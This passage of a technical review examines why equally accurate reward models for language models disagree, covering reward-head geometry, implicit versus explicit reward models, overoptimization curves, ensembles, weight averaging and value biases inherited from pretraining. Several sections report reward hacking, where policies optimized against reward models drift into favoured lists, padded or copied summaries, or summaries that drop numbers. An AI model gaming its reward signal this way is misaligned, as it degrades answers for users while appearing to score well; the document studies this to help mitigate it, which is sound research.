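where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible label. Language models have this form, with the next token as the label. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give identical probabilities everywhere, an invertible linear map connects their representations. This requires a diversity condition: after subtraction of a reference vector, the input vectors must span the whole representation space, and so must the label vectors. With M dimensions, that takes at least M + 1 labels.

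Two models can have nearly identical output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still represent inputs very differently. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models in which each input's representation points toward the vector for its correct label, but the label vectors have different neighbors in each model. As they lengthen the label vectors, the probabilities of wrong labels approach zero in both models, and so does the KL divergence between them, but the input representations stay as different as before. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

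Models that are close enough under a stricter distance do have similar representations. This distance compares log-probabilities, so it is sensitive to differences on unlikely labels. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for a representation with 4,096 dimensions.

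The image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained differed too much for the bound to apply, even with only two dimensions. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal, and they illustrate only that models can perform about equally well with different geometry.

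A reward model with a scalar head fails the diversity condition. A preference pair has only two labels, one for each answer, and the log-odds between them are w·(h₁ − h₂), so the label vectors span a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two reward models that gave the same preference probability for every possible pair would have the same score differences, but the rest of their internal geometry could still differ.

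The problem with KL divergence also applies to reward models. A score gap of 8 gives a preference probability of 99.97%, and a gap of 20 gives practically 100%. The Bradley-Terry loss is nearly the same for both, but reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the gap.

### What a representation allows a reward head to express

Two heads that share a representation can still disagree, but the representation limits how each can score answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies rewards of the form r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), where φ is the representation and g can be any function. Any such g must give the same score to answers that φ maps to the same point.

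They compare the reward model's loss with the lowest loss any preference predictor could achieve, and prove that the excess splits exactly into two terms. The embedding loss is the information about preferences lost when φ merges different answers. The agreement cost is the mismatch that remains because one score per answer can't express the preferences that φ preserves.

In their example, annotators compare three answers. Two thirds of the judgments favor the first answer over the second, two thirds favor the second over the third, and two thirds favor the third over the first. If a representation merges the first and third answers, the model must predict 50% for that pair. A finer representation separates all three, but scores still can't reproduce the cycle, because the three score differences around it must sum to zero, while the annotators' log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

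With the best possible scores, the excess loss in this example is about 0.057 per pair for either representation. The finer one only turns embedding loss into agreement cost. More generally, if g is unrestricted, a finer representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because g need not depend on the added detail. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions in their experiments, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings. That pattern would have to come from restrictions on the rewards they fitted, or from the fitting itself.

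Annotators often disagree about preference data, so the agreement penalty is probably real. The embedding loss is harder to apply to real reward models, because their representations have thousands of continuous coordinates and two different answers will hardly ever coincide exactly. On the other hand, an ordinary reward head is linear, which is a much tighter limit than Dong and colleagues impose. With the representation (q, l), a linear head can express any weighted sum of quality and length, including models A and B, but with q + l as its only feature it could express neither model.

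### Ten reward heads on one frozen network

Training several heads on one frozen network reproduces the relation between A and B in a real language model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine more heads, and trained all ten for half an epoch. Each head has 2,048 weights and computes its score from the same final-token representation, so CKA between any two of these reward models is exactly 1 on any inputs.

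The heads still gave different scores. Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance of rewards, on a scale from 1 to 20, across the ten heads on four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs.

| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of the score difference | Median variance of the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
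| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The variance of single scores across heads can exaggerate their disagreement, because it includes each head's arbitrary constant for the prompt. That constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. If the heads' deviations on the two answers were independent, the variance of the difference would be roughly twice that of a single score. It is much smaller, especially on Reasoning, where the heads' score differences were almost the same.

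Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) argue in a companion paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, that the remaining variance rules out constant offsets as the whole explanation. That is correct, but the variance doesn't establish that the heads rank answers differently. If one head gave a gap of 2 on some pair and another gave 4, the variance would be positive and both would still favor the same answer.

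How often heads reverse a ranking depends on the average gap between the two responses' scores. If the heads' score differences were normally distributed with a variance of 2.37 (a standard deviation of about 1.5), about a quarter of heads would reverse a pair with an average gap of 1, but only about one in 200 would reverse a pair with an average gap of 4. The average gaps on Reasoning could be small too, so the low variance there doesn't guarantee agreement.

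Some of the disagreement may also be left over from random initialization. Banerjee and colleagues' optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in each step. Over 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that declines from 0.00001, a weight can move by only about 0.01. Common initialization schemes give the weights of such a head a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. If the nine added heads were initialized this way, much of their initial randomness remained after training. Longer training would reduce the resulting disagreement only in directions that the data cover.

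The spread among heads can still be useful. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 heads together on a shared Llama-3.2-1B network, so the heads again had identical geometry. During reinforcement learning, they centered the rewards for each prompt and divided them by the variance across heads, which gives less weight to answers the heads disagree on. They used a separate reward model as the gold reward.

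With ordinary rewards, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B ended up worse than its starting point in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on how far it could move from that point. With the adjusted rewards, this fell to 5% to 7%. The benefit was smaller for Pythia-1.4B, which ended up worse in 16% to 38% of cases with ordinary rewards and 15% to 25% with adjusted ones. Disagreement between heads therefore appears to help identify unreliable rewards, even though comparing the heads' representations would show no difference.

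### Explicit and implicit reward models

Reward models can also diverge because they compute the score in different ways from the same network. An explicit reward model has a reward head. An implicit one has none, and takes its score from the probability that a language model assigns to the answer:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types from the same base models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

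To find out why implicit models often generalize worse, they analyzed how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer. They kept the hidden representations fixed. In an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where h represents the other answer, h⁺ the preferred answer and h⁻ the rejected one. The score rises if the other answer's representation is closer in direction to that of the preferred answer. Since representations often reflect meaning, an answer with the same meaning benefits even if it uses different words.

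In an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a position sum to one, so training the model to favor "yes" can lower the probability of "certainly" there. An answer that means the same as the preferred one can therefore lose reward.

Razin and colleagues prove this for a simple case with fixed representations and one-token answers. Both the implicit and explicit reward models learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. On tokens that didn't occur in training, the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy, because training doesn't change the difference between those tokens' rewards. The explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones in the same direction as in the training data. Both models have identical representations, so the difference in accuracy comes from how each computes the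 score.

An experiment with four small language models showed a more severe failure. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, on training prompts and on new ones. Razin and colleagues then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". The explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Pairwise agreement between the two types therefore also fell from 100% to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

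The gap was smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The implicit models were consistently less accurate than the explicit models on test pairs from the same dataset, and they also did worse when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject rather than wording, the implicit models did as well as the explicit models or better. When the researchers trained both types on mathematics instead, both had near-perfect accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset, but the implicit models were again less robust to changes in wording.

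These results are also evidence against a competing explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on a graph problem in which finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, but produced no correct solutions. On preference data, removing the reference model from the score didn't close the gap between implicit and explicit models.

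Outside the one-token proof, Razin and colleagues' comparison is less clean than the one between ten heads on a frozen network, because their experiments updated all parameters. The two types of reward model may therefore have ended up with different representations as well as different ways of computing the score. They learned different rewards despite sharing a base model, data and loss.

Implicit reward models come closer to satisfying the conditions of identifiability theory because they have a label for every token in the vocabulary. If two of them share a reference model and give every possible answer the same reward, up to a constant for each prompt, they must assign the same probability to every answer, since the probabilities sum to 1. If the diversity condition also holds, an invertible linear map connects their final representations. Explicit reward models have no such guarantee,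 and agreement on a finite set of preference pairs is far too little to provide one for either type.

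## Do equally accurate reward models disagree once a policy is optimized against one?

Equally accurate reward models do disagree once a policy is optimized against one of them, and the disagreement can grow as optimization continues. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* with sets of 25 reward models that had nearly the same test accuracy. Their study built on measurements of overoptimization and on early attempts to prevent it by combining reward models.

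### Overoptimization curves and the first ensembles

The measurements began with Gao and colleagues, who plotted gold reward against KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance. One value of α fitted reward models of every size, so larger models did better because their β was smaller. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons reward models of all sizes stayed close to chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

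*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues also proposed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this by comparing held-out loss with the gold reward of best-of-1,000 sampling. But most of their data points averaged several random seeds, which would hide differences between individual models. Two reward models could also produce different policies with the same gold reward, by selecting different answers that are equally good on average.

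In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the differences between seeds to use. They fine-tuned five reward models from one base model on the same data. Each had its own random initial reward head and saw the data in a different order. The researchers then combined the five scores by one of three rules:

- The mean rule takes the average score.
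- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance among the five scores.

Coste and colleagues followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller proxies. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. For best-of-n with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The mean rule led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

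Combining the five reward models could not have helped if they had all made the same errors, so changing only the fine-tuning seed must change some of those errors. However, Eisenstein and colleagues write that Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward model ensembles earlier, in 2022, and suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

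### Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their seeds

To test that suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: Base (220 million parameters), Large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

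Two of the three tasks used human preference pairs, with summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and assistant replies in Helpfulness. In the third, XSum/NLI, the reward model scored whether a summary was consistent with a news article. It was trained on a dataset about whether one text follows from another, so its accuracy is not pairwise.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Without it, the lowest or median of several models' scores would have been meaningless.

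A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the results. It came from a separate pretraining run but was trained on the same preference data, so it could share errors with the smaller models. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, to pick the better of two answers.

On held-out data, the T5-XL reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI. The standard deviations across the 25 models were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points respectively, and at most 1.2 points for any size and task. Test accuracy would therefore have given a developer little reason to prefer one model over another.

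But the choice had a large effect on which answers scored highest. The table shows how often two T5-XL reward models picked the same answer out of n samples from the starting policy.

| Task | n | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2 | 86% | 78% |
| TL;DR | 16 | 57% | 40% |
| TL;DR | 64 | 43% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 86% | 81% |
| Helpfulness | 16 | 55% | 44% |
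| Helpfulness | 32 | 47% | 35% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from 16 candidates in 55% to 61% of cases, across both tasks and all three sizes. Random picks would have differed in 94% of cases.

The rows for n = 2 give the pairwise agreement on the policy's own answers. Eisenstein and colleagues say their reward models agree on data like the training data, but they report only accuracy there. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate could agree on anywhere from 43% to 100% of the test pairs, and would agree on 59% if their errors were independent. The models may therefore already have disagreed on a fifth of the test pairs, so we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement appeared only when the policy's answers replaced the test set.

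If the reward models were also 71.4% accurate on the policy's TL;DR answers, 78% agreement between models with different pretraining seeds would correspond to a kappa of 0.46, and 86% agreement between models with the same pretraining seed would correspond to a kappa of 0.65. Both pairs would share many of their errors, but models with the same pretraining seed would share more.

### How much of the gain carries over?

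Two reward models can pick different answers and still score both highly, so Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each model's picks. With T5-XL on TL;DR, a random answer scored 0.67 on average. The answer a model picked as the best of 64 scored 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with a different one. So 89% of the apparent gain over a random answer carried over to models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% to the others.

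These shares hardly depend on n. With different pretraining seeds, 76% of the gain carried over for the best of two answers as well. This is the pattern expected of jointly Gaussian scores, where the share equals their correlation. Two such scores with a correlation of 0.76 also put a pair of answers in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.76)/π ≈ 0.77,

which is close to the measured 78%. Up to n = 64, the disagreement on ordinary pairs of the policy's answers was therefore enough to predict how much of the gain would fail to carry over.

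Best-of-64 is mild optimization. Its KL divergence is at most 3.2, and reinforcement learning goes much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR against one reward model and sampled five answers per prompt every 2,000 steps. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly two reward models ranked the answers. The correlation fell during training, particularly with a weak KL penalty and among reward models with different pretraining seeds.

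Part of this fall may be less worrying, because a strongly optimized policy tends to write similar answers each time, and two reward models can easily order near-identical answers differently even if they agree on everything else. The T5-XXL judge's scores are better evidence of harm, because they show whether the answers got worse. When a policy was optimized against a single reward model, those scores fell in several cases as the policy moved further from its starting point.

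Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these results to underspecification. Many reward models fit the preference data and do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

### The pretraining seed as a stand-in for internal difference

Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure internal geometry. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed started fine-tuning with identical representations, while models with different seeds started with different ones. The models with different seeds plausibly also ended up further apart internally, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because networks with different initial weights could still arrange their inputs in nearly the same geometry.

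Changing the seed changed the pretraining data as well as the initial weights, because no run got through the whole text collection and each model was trained on a different sample of it. Some of the disagreement could come from these differences in data rather than from how the models organized what they learned.

Sharing a pretraining seed doesn't remove most of the disagreement either. Reward models with the same seed still picked different answers from 16 candidates in 30% to 45% of cases. Fine-tuning must have produced these differences, either in the representations or in the reward heads, but we can't tell which from agreement figures alone.

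The design would allow a more direct test of whether geometry predicts divergence. The 25 reward models for each size and task form 300 pairs, 50 that share a pretraining seed and 250 that don't. Among the 250, where a shared seed can't explain why some pairs agree more than others, one could compare each pair's CKA with how often its two models pick the same best-of-16 answer.

### Ensembles across pretraining seeds

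Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models into ensembles of five. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared a pretraining run, while each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a different run. The table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-n with T5-XL reward models beat the starting policy's answer, with n = 64 on TL;DR and n = 32 on Helpfulness. For the T5-XXL rows, the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

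| Task and judge | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, T5-XXL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| TL;DR, PaLM 2 | 77.5% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Helpfulness, T5-XXL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Helpfulness, PaLM 2 | 77.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |

Pretraining ensembles had a clear advantage on TL;DR. On Helpfulness, PaLM 2 found no significant difference between the two kinds.

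How an ensemble combined its members' scores mattered less than which reward models were in it. Besides the mean, Eisenstein and colleagues tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. For pretraining ensembles of T5-XL models on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. The more cautious rules were slightly better only for smaller models, whose scores may have varied more.

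In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed overoptimization but didn't always prevent it. These are the average T5-XXL scores on Helpfulness for policies trained against T5-Base reward models. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
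| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays among outputs that all the reward models score fairly reliably, and the three columns are nearly equal. The differences grow as the penalty weakens. The pretraining ensemble loses the least, though its score also falls in the last row. For the larger reward models, the T5-XXL score never fell with pretraining ensembles, but they sometimes did only about as well as fine-tuning ensembles. With T5-XL on TL;DR and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for single reward models.

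On XSum/NLI, neither kind of ensemble improved much on single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a narrow goal such as factual consistency leads every model to the same simple strategy of rewarding short summaries with little content.

They are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues that ensembles can cure overoptimization. They point out that they used human preferences instead of labels from a gold reward model, and tested larger reward models on more tasks with longer optimization.

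### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found patterns in the answers of policies trained against pretraining ensembles that no member of the ensemble had penalized. On Helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected answers in the preference data. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

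An ensemble whose members all overrate lists gives lists a high score without any sign of disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They write the error of each of J reward models on an answer as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is specific to model j. If these parts are independent and the uⱼ have equal variance, then

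variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for a single answer. Adding members shrinks only the second term of the first formula. The common error c remains in full, and it doesn't appear in the disagreement at all.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the error the models share. If an answer's true quality were one point higher and every model's error one point lower, the scores would be the same. Rules that penalize variance, such as the uncertainty-weighted rule, therefore can't detect a shared preference for lists. Detecting it requires an outside standard, such as human judges or a program that checks answers. Eisenstein and colleagues instead suggest measuring how far an answer lies from the preference data, because far from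 the data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

If the errors of J reward models have average correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many members the ensemble has. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four public reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of 0.56 and a ceiling of 1.8.

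*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for accuracy. In its simplest example, m equally good models are combined optimally, and the resulting accuracy is

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ² the variance of each model's error and η the correlation between errors. With σ = 1, a single model is right 84% of the time. Five models reach 99% if their errors are uncorrelated but only 90% if the correlation is 0.5, and in that case no number of models would exceed 92%.

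Changing how the reward models' scores were combined didn't help in Afrin and Shihab's tests either. They used five reward models to select among 32 answers to each grade-school math problem. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer in 10.0% of 120 test problems, and five other rules did so in 7.5% to 10.8%, with no statistically clear difference from the average. The full ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did. The test left little room for differences, since the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt.

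### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation to score an answer as a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single network. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model with different data orders and slightly different training settings. In some cases, they also start the runs from different checkpoints of the earlier instruction training.

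Averaging the weights of two nonlinear networks normally produces a useless network, but it works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run stay linearly connected. This means that any weighted average of their weights gives a model whose accuracy is at least the same weighted average of their accuracies. For example, averaging two reward models that are each 70% accurate gives one that is at least 70% accurate. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this property on test data unlike the training data.

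In their summarization experiments, a policy trained against the weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. Averaging more models also delayed when the control reward, their equivalent of the gold reward, began to fall. They also found that averaging weights tends to remove the wrong labels that individual runs memorize, because each run memorizes them differently, while averaging scores retains them.

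But weight averaging also preserves errors that every run learns from the data, so it should not reduce a shared preference for lists. Nor can it combine models from different pretraining runs, the kind of diversity that helped most on TL;DR. Linear connection fails for networks trained separately from scratch, even when they start with the same random weights. This failure doesn't prove that their geometry differs, since just reordering one network's neurons would also cause it.

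### Newer ensembles and current models

Much of the later work is on more efficient ways to make ensemble members differ. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges the parts of a mixture-of-experts reward model into one, reviews several of these. One design puts many reward heads on a shared network, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Another gives each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights inside the network's layers. *UMM-RM* reports that a comparison of the two found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking. This would fit the idea that diversity inside the network matters as well as diversity in the heads, although adapters also add trainable weights.

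*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats disagreement among reward models as useful information about people. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The method adds reward models one at a time to correct the remaining mismatch, then trains a separate policy against each, and these policies are meant to diverge. But the reward models are matched to annotators on pairs of answers from the starting policy, which doesn't guarantee that the optimized policies will differ as annotators do.

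Limited preference data still constrain optimization with current models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on Qwen3, a recent family of open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

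√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 17%. Once K is well above log M, further optimization brings no additional gain and risks overoptimization.

It is less certain whether the pretraining seed has as large an effect in current models. T5-XL is small by today's standards, and pretraining a modern language model five times would be very expensive. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Afrin and Shihab varied the pretraining seed. Afrin and Shihab also built each two-member ensemble from a single model family, so they couldn't compare ensembles within a family to ensembles across families.

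*Co-RL* (2026) offers indirect evidence from current base models, since it tested them on problem solving instead of reward modeling. The average kappa between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.38 across families. The choice of base model therefore affects which errors a model makes, though models from different families still share many errors. Because families differ in architecture, pretraining data and seed, this comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

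## Where do differences between equally accurate reward models come from?

Two reward models with the same accuracy may differ because they started from different base models, learned from different preference data, or were trained with different methods or random seeds. Researchers call it model multiplicity when many models perform equally well on some measure but differ in other ways. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces it to developers' choices in building a model, underspecification, and randomness in training.

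Equally accurate models can give different outputs for some inputs, which the literature calls predictive multiplicity, or achieve the same performance through different internal mechanisms, which it calls procedural multiplicity. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the random causes of both. They trained networks in groups of 100, varying one factor per group: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Among equally accurate networks, different initial weights often caused more disagreement in predictions than the other two factors. For tabular data, they generally also led to the least overlap in the input features behind the same prediction.

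A reward model takes nearly all its initial weights from the base model, so these results suggest that the choice of base model matters. The results come from small classifiers of images and tables, but they fit Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models with different pretraining seeds disagree more than those that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

### Scoring every possible one-token answer

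Exhaustive token search lets researchers compare reward models without choosing test answers. They give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Google's Gemma 2. The scores rank all one-token answers, including those that a policy would almost never produce.

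*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* applied this method to ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. One developer had trained two of them, one from each family, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

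To find out what such differences depend on, the researchers computed Kendall's tau between the token rankings of every pair of models. They then tested whether correlations were higher for pairs with the same base model, the same developer, a similar size or a similar RewardBench rank. This design comes from representational similarity analysis, but it compares rankings of scores instead of activations, so it measures how similarly the models behave and provides no direct evidence about their internal geometry.

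Base model alone explained 27% of the variance. In a regression on all four factors, RewardBench rank accounted for almost all of the explained variance. The best regression kept rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (coefficient 0.05) and explained 80% of the variance.

The base model may still be important, since the two factors overlap. The three highest-ranked of the ten models were all based on Gemma. The measure of rank similarity may also have exaggerated how much rank explains. It equals 1 when a model is compared with itself and at most 0.5 for two different models, while the other three measures equal 1 for many pairs of different models. If the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself, rank would have explained those entries best. The 27% is therefore better read as an association than as the base model's separate contribution.

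### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

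For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

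The preference is relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to the positive prompts and lower as answers to the negative ones, consistent with a real preference for care. But the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both kinds of prompt. A real preference for loyalty should not make a model rank it higher as the worst thing in the world, so these differences may reflect something other than values, such as word frequency. The earlier study found that many reward models score more frequent words higher,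 even after controlling for how positive the words are.

### Tracing the bias to the base models

Christian and colleagues then tested the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for negative prompts. These differences appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

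They also computed an implicit reward from the two language models. The log-ratio of their probabilities can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. To validate the score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score ranked all ten as the largest changes.

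For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score among the 85,517 tokens that the two models share. "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. A chance effect of one training run would be unlikely to recur so consistently. This suggests a cause shared by the models within each family, such as their pretraining data, although this comparison isn't enough to identify it.

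The match between base models and reward models is good evidence that the bias begins before preference training, but it doesn't show how the reward model inherits it. The language model computes the probability of "freedom" from the representation at the end of the prompt, before processing that word, whereas the reward model computes the reward from the representation after the word. Similar rankings therefore don't establish that the reward head uses the same features as the language model, or even that those features survive fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues did not measure the reward models' internal representations, and they call for interpretability research to find the mechanism.

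### How much preference data removes the bias?

Public reward models differ in many ways besides the base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They trained one model from each base on about 77,000 preference pairs collected by the developer Skywork, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

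In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was largest at the first checkpoint. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". About a third of the way through training, the gap stabilized without closing. Across datasets of different sizes, it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap.

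That figure is uncertain. With 16 pairs per training step, the gap in the Skywork runs stopped narrowing after roughly 50,000 to 65,000 pairs, before the models had seen the whole dataset. It therefore isn't clear why a somewhat larger dataset should succeed. The training schedule or the content of the pairs may also have mattered.

The result also doesn't extend to all base models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two models remained after training on 106,000 pairs, and in the Skywork runs its preference for communion seemed, if anything, to grow.

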